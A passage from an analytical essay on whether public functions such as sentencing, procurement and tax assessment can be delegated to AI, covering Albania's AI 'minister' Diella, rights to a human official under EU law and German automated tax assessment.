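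The argument grew out of a debate about privatisation. Dorfman and Harel had argued that people act for the public only if they defer to the public's view of what is right rather than their own, within an institution that elected politicians can continually guide. Private contractors fail this test because they answer to a contract that fixes their duties in advance. A machine inside a ministry is harder to exclude this way. Politicians could change its instructions every day, and it might follow them more faithfully than civil servants do. The argument against machines must therefore be that only a participant in public life can defer, and that a system which follows instructions is not a participant. People who regard the state mainly as a provider of good outcomes will find this unconvincing, since the lack of such deference makes no difference to anything they can observe.

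*The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) makes a related argument about public administration. It warns that the loss of publicness is likely to persist even if engineers overcome the bias and opacity of machine learning, which much of the literature focuses on. It also finds that existing administrative law cannot fully address this loss. Both arguments stop short of a ban. Dorfman and Harel conclude that the lack of public character bears on whether using AI is legitimate and desirable, so other considerations could outweigh it.

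Israel's Supreme Court has accepted similar reasoning about private companies. In 2004 Israel's parliament authorised one privately managed prison, which the government expected to save money and improve conditions. The court struck down the law in November 2009, by eight votes to one, before the prison had taken any inmates. It held that giving a profit-making company the power to imprison people violated their rights to liberty and dignity whatever the conditions inside, and it did not find that the company would treat prisoners worse than the state did.

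The ruling is a precedent for the idea that who uses force can matter, however well they use it, but it is a weaker precedent against machines. The court objected partly because the company would profit from holding people captive, and software owned by the prison service would create no such profit. Israel's prison service could also argue that such software is only equipment, like an electronic lock. The German court that upheld the company-run psychiatric hospital in Hesse likewise gave weight to the absence of a profit motive and to continued state control. Neither case settles how a court should treat a machine that makes no profit and follows official instructions.

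It is also unclear how much citizens value the identity of the decision-maker for its own sake. In a laboratory experiment by Engel and colleagues, participants earned money through a tedious task and paid 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to charities from a list of ten. They could pay to replace a random choice of charity with a vote. The more influence a voting system gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most participants also expected the vote to favour charities they liked, and Engel and colleagues conclude that they wanted influence mainly as a way to get the result they preferred. The decision was minor and the study did not compare human officials with machines, so the finding may not extend to prison sentences. Even if most people cared only about results, a defendant could still have a right to a human judge.

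### Functions that states already reserve

Several states have rules or promises that reserve certain functions for humans, although the older ones were not written with AI in mind.

| Rule or commitment | What it reserves | Whom or what it was meant to exclude | How strictly it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules on "inherently governmental" work | Work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it, such as commanding troops or deciding policy | Private contractors | Agencies must follow the rules, but Congress can make exceptions |
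| Article 33(4) of Germany's Basic Law (1949) | The regular exercise of sovereign powers | People outside the professional civil service | It is part of the constitution but applies only "as a rule" |
| Preamble of the EU's AI Act (2024) | The final decision in a court case | Machines | It guides how courts read the Act but creates no duty by itself |
| Joint position of the American and Chinese presidents (2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Machines | It is a political promise without any inspections |

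Under the American list of reserved functions, contractors may collect information and draft recommendations as long as federal employees keep real control of the decision. The same standard could apply to AI, and it would require officials to do more than sign off on a system's recommendation. But the list has exceptions. Tax collection generally counts as inherently governmental, yet in 2015 Congress required the federal tax agency to use private collectors for some old debts.

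Some reasons for excluding contractors from state functions do not apply to machines. A contractor may put profit first or go on strike, which software does not do. Other reasons apply to both contractors and machines. Civil servants swear an oath and face discipline for breaking it, and they can refuse an unlawful order, which makes them a check on the rulers they serve. Anyone who wants to extend an old list of functions closed to contractors to cover AI has to say which of these reasons the list was based on.

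Extending the list may also be difficult in Germany because the required chain of legitimacy from voters to officials already has exceptions for private bodies. Engel gives superior expertise as one possible justification for these exceptions, and a government could try to justify using a very accurate machine on the same ground. To reject that argument, a court would have to hold that expertise can excuse the lack of an official appointment but not the lack of a human being.

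The nuclear commitment has a different basis from the non-delegable core. The main reason for human control here is that a machine acting on a false alarm could kill millions of people, and nobody could correct the mistake. Accountability is a weaker reason, because after a nuclear war there may be no parliament left to hold a president to account. The argument from false alarms is about reliability, so in principle it would not rule out a sufficiently reliable machine. But no one can test such a machine in a real nuclear crisis, and two automated arsenals might respond to each other faster than either government could intervene.

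Most newer laws on automation do not reserve any functions for humans. The French and German rules on automated decisions, for example, mainly set conditions under which agencies may automate. Legislators have therefore been more willing to bar contractors from doing the state's work than to bar machines from it.

### Albania's AI minister

Political office is a good test of which functions to reserve for humans because ministers are supposed to answer in person for what their departments do. In September 2025, Albania became known as the first country with an AI minister. The minister, Diella, had begun that January as a chatbot that helped people use government websites. It has an actor's face and voice and runs on an OpenAI model in Microsoft's cloud, according to *Albania is Showing the Perils of Outsourcing Democracy to Algorithms* (Jasperse, 2025). Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that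 Diella would make public tenders completely free of corruption, since nobody could bribe or intimidate it.

The government made the case for Diella's appointment in a speech that the avatar gave to parliament. It argued that the constitution refers to duties, accountability and transparency, not "chromosomes, of flesh or blood", and that Diella embodied these as strictly as any human colleague. Jasperse, an Albanian-born lawyer, replied that the constitution assumes ministers have human agency and can be held accountable. Her argument is stronger, because parliament cannot make a chatbot suffer for breaching a duty.

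Diella was never legally a minister. The president's decree of 12 September 2025 appointed Rama as prime minister and made him responsible for the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul this provision and a related one in the decree that appointed the cabinet. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry with no basis in the constitution.

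The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which gives the court's reasons. The court found that it could not review the decrees as general rules, because they affected only the prime minister. The members of parliament could not bring a dispute between branches of government, because they were not a party to one. The court also could not examine whether Diella was eligible for office, because no actual office-holder existed. It added that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers.

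The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program for processing data in public procurement. It said Diella is not a person, has no rights of its own and cannot act independently in law. It also said Diella is not a ministry, because it has no organisation, assets or legal liability. Two dissenting judges would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

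The decision protects the principle that public office is for human beings, but it lets Diella keep the title of minister. The rules on who may become a minister did not apply to Diella because it is not a person, so a government that gives a chatbot the title avoids the checks that a human appointee would face. The legal consequences are limited because a person with the necessary power must still sign any binding act, but the political consequences may be larger if voters blame a machine for a bad contract instead of the person who signed it.

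The actor Anila Bisha, who objected to the use of her face and voice for the avatar, has already had to seek redress from the people and institutions behind it. She asked for €1 million in damages, and the German broadcaster DW reported that she sued the cabinet, the state's information technology agency, a private company and Rama.

Diella's work has so far been modest. It was not yet evaluating tenders in August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In November the government presented a new procurement system that it was about to start building. The system would use Diella to assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, help draft tender documents and support the evaluation of bids. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, states that technology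 will support every stage but humans will make the decisions. On paper, Albania has therefore stayed at the most cautious end of the scale of delegation. Whether officials will make real decisions depends on how often they depart from the software's ranking of bids, which nobody can know before the system exists.

Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that in December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors obtained measures against eight people, including the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella. The prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. These are allegations, and they do not concern Diella's own output. But they illustrate why using an AI system may not make tenders incorruptible, since people who cannot bribe a machine may still be able to bribe those who build it,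 configure it or choose its data.

### Five functions and the problem of the tax bill

Engin and colleagues leave it to others to work out where the non-delegable core begins in each field. The table below applies their four criteria to five functions.

| Function | Fundamental rights? | Coercive power? | Irreversible consequences? | Judgement nobody can specify in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
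| Assessing tax | Property, but the state can usually repay it | Yes | Rarely | Seldom, apart from vague terms such as "reasonable" |
| Seizing property for unpaid tax | Yes, especially if it is a home | Yes | Often, once someone else has bought the property | Sometimes, for example in cases of illness or hardship |
| Steering a bus | Life and safety | No | Yes, if someone dies | Sometimes, in unforeseen emergencies |
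| Sentencing | Yes | Yes | Yes, because nobody can give back years in prison | Yes, unless the law fixes the sentence |
| Legislating | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, even if parliament later repeals the law | Yes |

Sentencing and legislating are the clearest candidates for functions reserved for humans. An AI system could still draft a bill or summarise a defendant's history, but judges and elected representatives would have to make the decisions. Ilves and colleagues suggest letting AI agents adjust detailed rules with little human involvement, which would be hard to defend wherever those rules impose duties.

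For Engin and colleagues, the core covers only decisions that exercise governing authority. They join their criteria with "or", so such a decision seems to belong in the core if it meets any one of them. Steering a bus does not exercise governing authority, so it falls outside the core even though a collision can kill. A city's decision to license driverless buses does exercise that authority and may lead to deaths, so people would have to make it.

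Tax assessment is a harder case because issuing a tax bill exercises governing authority and imposes a duty to pay, which meets the criterion of coercive power, yet states already issue tax bills that no official has considered. Engel gives the older example of traffic lights, which replaced police officers long ago. A driver must stop at a red light even though no official has considered whether that driver needs to, and hardly anyone thinks this is illegitimate. So either much of ordinary government is wrong, or coercive power alone does not make a decision non-delegable.

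A strict defender could accept that automated tax bills are illegitimate and require an official to consider each one. Officials could get through millions of bills only by approving each in seconds, and Engin and colleagues reject such nominal involvement. Giving each bill proper attention would take an enormous staff, most of whom would spend their time checking arithmetic.

A more common answer is that when the law fixes the penalty, the legislature has already made the decision, leaving the machine no choice. This is the same as the test of discretion, and it explains why automated fines for running a red light are acceptable. But it cannot be the only test, because it would also let a machine impose a mandatory life sentence, which most defenders of reserved functions would want to prevent.

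Perhaps no single test can determine which functions must remain human. In *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, an interview published by the Swedish Institute for Futures Studies, a researcher describes a scale from policy-making to routine administration and suggests, as a working hypothesis, that different kinds of decision may have to meet different standards of legitimacy. This fits the intuition that calculating a tax bill needs less human involvement than sentencing a defendant. To be useful, the hypothesis would have to specify the standards, because otherwise a government could automate any decision by declaring it routine.

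Engin and colleagues provide part of an answer. They have a separate category for decisions that become harmful only in large numbers, such as the removal of millions of social media posts. For these, they require people to monitor the results continuously and have the power to correct them, but not to take part in each decision. Tax assessment seems to suit this approach. Overcharging one person by €40 does limited harm, but a system that overcharges everyone with two employers harms a whole group, and an official who looked at one bill at a time might never notice. However, Engin and colleagues designed this category for decisions that do not individually meet the criteria, so they would have to relax the criterion of coercive power to include tax.

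Governments could reserve for humans the decision to use force. A tax assessment creates a debt, which the tax office can cancel or refund if it has been paid. A seizure takes away someone's car or home, which the office may be unable to get back after a sale. Under this approach, coercive power would require a human decision only in combination with another criterion, such as irreversible consequences. An official would therefore have to decide whether to seize a home, though software could send the tax bill.

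This would match existing practice better than a ban on all automated coercion, and it would put human attention where mistakes do the most damage. It would not protect people who pay a wrong bill because they are frightened or don't notice the error, since their cases never reach seizure. The official would also need the power to reopen the assessment. If the official may check only whether the deadline has passed, the seizure of a house will still depend on an automated assessment that the official cannot correct.

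## The case for a right to a human official

A taxpayer who would pay a wrong bill because the letter frightens her needs someone to talk to long before anyone threatens to seize her home. With a right to a human official, the state could automate its work as long as anyone who wants to deal with a person can do so. The lawyers who posed the 2017 question mentioned a right to a human driver and a right to talk to a human tax official at some point, which would make very different demands on the state.

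### Four different rights

People who want "a right to a human" may be asking for any of four things.

| Right | What a tax office would have to do | What a bus operator would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| To speak to a human | Staff a telephone line or counter, though the person who answers may have no power to change the bill | Staff a control room or helpline that passengers can reach from the bus |
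| To be heard by a human before a decision | Tell the taxpayer what it intends to charge, and have an official consider her reply before the bill takes effect | Have an official hear the passenger before it imposes a penalty fare or a ban |
| To have a human decide | Have an official consider every bill | Have an official decide every penalty and ban and, if steering counts, put a driver on every bus |
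| To human review afterwards | Have an official with power to cancel the bill reconsider it if the taxpayer objects | Have an official reconsider penalties and refused claims for compensation |

Only the right to a human decision rules out full automation. If a tax office sends out five million bills a year and 2 per cent of taxpayers object, a right to human review requires officials to consider 100,000 cases, while a right to a human decision requires them to consider all five million. A right to speak to someone may cost less than either, but an employee who sees only the information the caller can see, and cannot change any of it, will not help much.

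These rights are hard to apply to driving, because there is no time for a hearing before a bus brakes. A passenger who wants a human to make such decisions therefore needs a human driver. If she wants help with a wheelchair ramp, a staff member who doesn't drive could provide it.

### Dignity and being understood

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) retells how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check using data from the web had flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq, an American law professor, rejects a general right to a human decision but accepts that cases like Taylor's explain why people want one.

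People want a human official partly because they want to be understood. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. A tax office's software may record that a shop's income fell by half without recording that its owner spent the year nursing her husband. Solove and Matsumi add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Language models have weakened the point about quantifiable data, but the shopkeeper may still want to explain herself to someone who knows what such a year is like.

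Others appeal to dignity. Huq distrusts the word, citing a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five different senses. He also doubts that people always feel more respected by a human. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes her or people like her. Users of the therapy chatbot Woebot reported that it was easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

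This is a good objection to requiring everyone to see an official. It has less force against an optional right, because a claimant who finds it humiliating to see an official can use the machine instead. The harder problem is keeping the human service from becoming worse than the automated one. If few people choose to see an official, the office may cut its staff, and those who still need a person will wait longest.

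### Judgment by someone who could stand in one's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that, regardless of skill, it matters that the person who judges can also be judged. They would therefore accept robot judges once robots can also be defendants. A juror who votes to convict a neighbour knows that a jury could one day try her. That thought, "there but for the grace of god", makes the verdict something that citizens impose on one another, and so a form of self-rule. They do not claim that juries arose for this reason, but they think it explains some central features of jury trials and is among the best reasons to keep them.

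In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez connect this idea to mercy. They argue that a judge who could be in the defendant's position finds it easier to be merciful, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. They offer this as a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines come to produce better results in every respect.

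The argument fits some officials better than others. A tax inspector pays tax and may receive a wrong bill herself, but a US immigration judge who is a citizen decides whether to deport people without facing deportation. If judgment requires a real chance of changing places, asylum decisions by human judges already do not meet that requirement. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could require only that a judge be the kind of being who can suffer exile or prison, but their argument would then rely more on shared human vulnerability than on reciprocity between citizens.

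Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that changing places is a formal ideal that serves other ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. Bus driving may illustrate his point. A driver has a strong reason to avoid a crash because she is sitting at the front of the bus. Software has no such reason, but if tests show that it crashes less often, passengers don't need it to have one. The reply is weaker for criminal trials, because changing places may also be meant to ensure that free people answer only to their equals. An operator can test whether an AI judge is careful, but good test results would not make it the defendant's equal.

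Huq objects that mercy cannot support any right, because officials grant it at their discretion and nobody is entitled to it. A person can still have a right to ask for it. The electrician whose tax debt would ruin her has no right to have it waived, but the law could entitle her to put her case to someone who is free to waive it. Such a right would require a human official to handle requests for leniency and serious penalties, and would leave software to calculate the original bill.

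### Whether automation could give officials time to listen

Cary Coglianese, who defended automated decisions with Lehr in 2017, thinks people who want human contact should seek a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision. In The Regulatory Review's *Empathy in an Automated State*, he argues that a right to a human decision would deny the public more accurate and less biased decisions, and that human officials are often not empathic anyway. A right to empathy would give people who face life-altering decisions a chance to have another person listen to them. Automation could make this easier to provide, because civil servants could become "empathy workers" once software has taken over the routine work and cut the backlog. If agencies do not offer this themselves, he expects courts may have to decide when they must.

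Even if a court orders an agency to provide an hour with an official, it cannot make the official care. The agency also needs the budget to staff these meetings. Governments often automate to save money, and a finance ministry may prefer to cut the posts that software has freed. The proposal would therefore need a staffing rule, such as a maximum waiting time for an appointment.

It also separates listening from deciding. A grieving widower may be glad to talk to a kind official about a benefit that has ended. But if the agency stopped it because of a wrong date of death, he needs an official who can correct the date. Sympathy from someone who can't may make him angrier. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people are more willing to comply when they feel an official has treated them fairly, although Huq notes that other researchers have challenged that evidence.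 An agency that used the finding to calm people without listening for errors would be misusing it.

### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

Huq argues that because people choose a system's goals and training data, every current decision involves humans. A right to a human decision must therefore require a human at a particular moment, after the machine has classified someone. He then rejects each of the usual reasons for thinking that moment matters.

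One answer he gives is that machines often make fewer mistakes than people in decisions that agencies make in large numbers and have plenty of past data on. The law also does not guarantee everyone a correct decision, since even criminal courts accept some risk of convicting the innocent. But much of his evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will offend again. Taylor's problem was wrong information about her past, and an official who is poor at predicting crime may still be able to see that a file describes someone else.

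People also want a human because they have something to explain. Huq has several objections to this argument, mainly that reviewers may add more errors than they remove. After the US Supreme Court stopped treating federal sentencing guidelines as binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and almost doubled in some jurisdictions. Studies also found that probation officers' predictions became less accurate when they overrode a risk-assessment tool. Huq adds that the people who appeal may be those with the most money or education, whether or not they are right. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* illustrates this with wealthy parents who get their children's deservedly low grades raised.

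Suppose a machine wrongly refuses 200 valid benefit claims. A thousand people appeal, 120 with valid claims and 880 without. Human reviewers correct 96 of the 120 wrong refusals but wrongly approve 132 of the 880 invalid claims. Total errors rise from 200 to 236, as Huq fears, but the number of people wrongly denied a benefit falls from 200 to 104. Huq would point out that the money paid on the 132 invalid claims might have gone to someone in need. Still, an agency can recover an overpayment more easily than it can make up for an eviction caused by a wrong refusal, so a state may reasonably accept more errors in total to have fewer of the worse kind. Whether real reviewers correct this many errors is a separate question about human oversight.

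Huq next argues that new information is often irrelevant, because many laws list in advance the facts that count. Under a fixed speed limit, for example, a car's owner cannot contest a ticket by explaining that the road was empty. But even the most rigid rule gives the wrong result when an agency applies it to the wrong facts, so she can still object that someone else was driving.

He would also rather repair the system than correct one case at a time, since better data would help everybody. He accepts that individual cases may help reveal a wider fault. Correcting them also matters to the people concerned. Taylor, for example, needed somewhere to live and could not wait for the software to be improved.

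The remaining arguments concern how a state ought to act. Some people think it must give reasons and treat each person as an individual. Huq answers that states often act without giving reasons, that designers build reasons into a system beforehand, and that human officials generalise too. This does not fully answer a claimant who asks why the agency refused *her*, since the reasons for a system's design may not explain its result in her case. Huq has more sympathy for the worry that automation gives the state too much power, but he doubts, probably rightly, that individuals could correct the imbalance by separately demanding a human official.

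Huq rejects that right and tentatively suggests "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common performance standards. He leaves it to later work to explain what privacy, equality and due process would add. A claimant could then challenge a bad system in court but would have no complaint about a rare mistake by a good one, since Huq holds that an error alone does not prove a wrong.

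Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* reaches a similar position by comparing the typical faults of people, who decide similar cases inconsistently, with those of machines, which overlook relevant differences between cases. It argues that once machines are good enough that human intervention makes the service worse, the right to individual consideration may have to shrink, and courts should pay more attention to how agencies buy and validate their systems.

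A state could grant both rights. Testing finds faults that affect thousands of people, most of whom would never complain, and human review can find unusual cases that testers missed. Huq's argument also has a weakness that has grown since 2020. He excludes machines from decisions with an ethical element because he thinks the technology cannot handle them, and he denies that any general moral principle forbids their use. Language models now produce detailed moral arguments about individual cases. If they become good at this, Huq will have to let them decide such cases or appeal to the kind of moral principle he rejected.

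### What European data protection law guarantees

The nearest thing to a general right to a human decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
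- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

For a tax office, the exception for decisions authorised by law matters most. Parliament can pass a law that lets the office send bills automatically, and Article 22 then requires safeguards, but not specifically human involvement. The article therefore restrains an agency that automates on its own initiative much more than it restrains a legislature.

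The human intervention may also be superficial. Tech Policy Press's *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the law gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of a review afterward. A reviewer might reconsider the whole case or only check that the software ran properly.

The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to evade with its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a public agency could not avoid Article 22 by calling its software advisory if its officials followed nearly every recommendation.

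In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in the check. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The ruling makes any appeal to a human more useful, because a person who knows which facts counted against her can say which of them are wrong.

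The United Kingdom has moved away from this model by offering human review afterwards in place of a general right to have a human decide. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement unless they use sensitive data, but they must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

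The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws to cut businesses' costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). It would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The second change would matter more to banks than to tax offices, which rely on authorisation by law.

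The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, by the count in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. It can then begin negotiating with the governments, and the existing Article 22 applies until they produce a new law.

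### Good administration and the right to a counter

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the basis of Ponce Solé's argument about discretion, also bears on human contact. It entitles people to have the EU's institutions handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. It also gives them the right to be heard before a measure that would harm them is taken, to see their file and to be given reasons for decisions. The article binds the EU's own bodies, but the Court of Justice applies similar general principles to national authorities when they carry out EU law. Article 41 does not specify that the listener must be human, though its drafters in 2000 may have taken that for granted. A court would therefore have to decide whether a chatbot that reads and answers a person's objection has "heard" that person.

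Laws that protect counters and telephone lines are more concrete. A Brussels ordinance of 2024 moves administrative procedures online but requires public bodies to offer a reception desk, a telephone service and contact by post. It makes an exception where this would burden them disproportionately, which could matter most in small offices. Spain generally lets individuals choose whether to deal with the administration electronically. In June 2022 France's Council of State ruled that the government could make foreigners apply online for residence permits only if it offered another route to people who could not manage the online procedure even with help. In the Swiss canton of Geneva, 94 per cent of voters approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity" in June 2023, which includes a right to a life offline.

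These rules protect access, and most of them arose because some people cannot use a website, but none ensures that a human decides. A clerk at a Brussels counter could type a resident's answers into a form and hand her the software's refusal without being able to change it.

### When people prefer a human

Some communities have chosen human judgment over a more effective automated system. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, dropped a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Huq recounts that officials gave in to pressure from residents and went back to choosing the sites themselves, with far less success. The episode shows how strongly people can distrust a system that works, though one city with a history of poisoned water is a poor guide to what taxpayers elsewhere want.

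Experiments can separate the reasons for such preferences. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, mentions research on a "human-AI fairness gap", the tendency to see human judges as fairer than AI judges. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) found this gap in two experiments in which people assessed imagined legal cases. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when people could interpret its decisions. Participants seemed to favour human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they doubted that a machine would let people speak or would understand them.

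If that is the main reason, the preference should weaken as people see machines decide well. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually call for AI to make government decisions. But the experiments predate today's chatbots, and judging an imagined case is different from waiting for a decision on your own benefits. They also measure what most people think, while a right to a human official matters most to people the machine serves badly. Even if nine in ten users are happy with a tax office's chatbot, the office could still need a staffed telephone line for the tenth, whose bill is based on someone else's income.

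## How tax assessment is automated and with what results

Germany is a useful place to follow a tax bill, because its law sets out when software may issue one alone and some of its states publish figures on how often this happens. Imagine a nurse in Erfurt, the capital of the state of Thuringia, who files an income tax return for 2024. It passes through up to five stages:

1. Early in 2025, her employer reports her wages and the tax it has withheld, and her health insurer reports her contributions.
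2. She files online and adds what only she knows, such as the length of her commute. The reported figures count as her own statement unless she enters different ones.
3. Software compares her entries with the reported data and runs the return through a risk filter, which looks for signs that something needs checking.
4. If the filter finds nothing, the software calculates her tax and issues the bill.
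5. If it does find something, an official examines the return, or only the doubtful part of it, before the bill goes out.

The second stage saves the taxpayer some typing but makes her answerable for figures that others sent. If the insurer confuses her with someone of the same name, the software detects no discrepancy, because the insurer's figure now counts as hers. She has a month to object to the bill. Even after that, the tax office must correct it if wrong data from the insurer cost her money, but only if somebody notices the mistake.

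In spring 2026, five German states including Thuringia began a pilot in which the tax office prepares people's returns. Moschinski (2026) reports in *Ämter übernehmen die Steuererklärung* that about 45,000 people in Schleswig-Holstein have let the office do so. A separate app lets people file with one click, and Berlin's state parliament recorded that 60,709 people had signed up by 12 June (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2026). In both schemes, taxpayers check a return instead of preparing it. People with simple tax affairs will welcome this, but someone who approves a ready-made return may not think of a deduction it leaves out.

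### What the Fiscal Code requires

Section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code has allowed fully automated tax assessment since 2017. Tax offices can issue, correct or cancel an assessment by automation alone, using the information they hold and the taxpayer's entries, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case (Haufe, *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung*).

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the federal parliament's research service, explain that German tax offices also have a duty to investigate the facts themselves, including facts in the taxpayer's favour. Software that accepted every return would breach that duty. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* describes the risk filter as how offices fulfil it, since officials must check by hand whatever the filter flags. But a filter built to catch evasion does little for people who pay too much. If the nurse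 forgets to claim her commute, nothing in her return looks suspicious, so the software calculates her tax from what she entered and bills her too much.

Section 88(5) sets minimum conditions for the filter, which Daly (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration*, summarises:

- A sufficient number of returns, chosen at random, must go to officials for full examination.
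- Officials must examine the returns that the filter flags.
- Officials must be able to pick out further returns themselves.
- The authorities must regularly review whether the filter is meeting its aims.

The random checks matter most, because without them an office would learn only about the kinds of error the filter is designed to detect. The law does not specify how many checks are "sufficient". It also bars the authorities from publishing details of the filter if doing so could endanger the consistency and lawfulness of taxation, so outsiders may have no way to judge whether enough checks are made.

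Taxpayers can also bring in an official themselves. The return has a field for anything they think an official should consider, and filling it in counts as a reason for human handling. A nurse who is unsure whether she can deduct the cost of a training course abroad can explain this in the field, and an official will look at her case before the bill goes out. Taxpayers therefore have something close to a right to a human decision on request, without having to find an error first.

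Few people will use the field for this purpose unless they know what it does. Tax offices in the state of Baden-Württemberg tell taxpayers about automated processing in a general notice on their websites and do not ask for consent, according to a finance ministry reply in *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026). The field would also lose its value if tax software or chatbots filled it in by default, because officials would go back to reading every return.

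### How many returns no official sees

Baden-Württemberg assessed 18 per cent of its income tax cases without an official in 2025. In Thuringia, the share was about 38 per cent for employees and 12 per cent for business owners, the self-employed, farmers and landlords, according to the Thüringer Finanzministerium's *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*. Together these were 233,386 returns, just over a quarter of the state's income tax cases. Both states apply the same federal code, but their taxpayers or filter settings may differ. Because the filters are secret, it is hard for outsiders to tell which explains the gap.

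Schmidt, in *The Exclusively Automation-Based Tax Assessment of § 155 (4) S. 1 AO*, calls full automation a new model for German tax enforcement, but in both states officials still handle most returns, and some types of income always go to them. Saxony's audit office, the Sächsischer Rechnungshof (2026), found that officials had so far manually processed every return that declared cryptocurrency transactions, because the form did not collect enough information to decide the case. The European Commission thinks German tax offices are still digitalising too slowly, according to dpa-AFX's *Brüssel mahnt zähe Steuer-Digitalisierung in Deutschland an* (2026).

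The 18 per cent figure became public in a misleading form. Social Democratic members of the state parliament understood the finance minister to have said that AI was processing these returns, and asked for the legal basis. The ministry replied that the filter uses no AI, but the University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* lists automated checking of returns as a use of machine learning in German tax administration. The ministry is the better authority on its own software in Baden-Württemberg, but the confusion suggests that even interested outsiders know little about it.

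North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, has added AI to its filter. In May 2025, four of its tax offices began testing a tool that learns patterns from data and identifies returns that need no check, and four more joined in October. Gestaltende Steuerberatung's *Nordrhein-Westfalen weitet Pilotprojekt aus* (2026) reports that the state planned to use the tool statewide from spring 2026 and is also developing it for the other states. The tool does not calculate anyone's tax, but no official will see the returns it selects, so an overlooked error in one of them will probably go uncorrected.

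North Rhine-Westphalia expected the tool to make processing faster and more accurate, according to PwC Deutschland's *Nordrhein-Westfalen setzt als erstes Bundesland auf Künstliche Intelligenz in der Steuerveranlagung* (2025). Automation does not guarantee faster processing. In Thuringia, employees waited an average of 41.4 days for their tax bills in 2025, almost six days longer than in 2024, even though software issued more than a third of those bills on its own. The ministry blames changed filing deadlines, which made returns arrive in waves.

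The accuracy of automated assessment is harder to establish. Thuringia's tax offices received 101,755 objections in 2025, about 15,500 of them over a property tax reform, and taxpayers brought 941 new court cases. The court ruled for the tax office in 217 cases and at least partly for the taxpayer in 55, while most of the others ended in a withdrawal or a settlement. These figures combine automated bills with the rest, so it is unclear from them which kind contains more mistakes.

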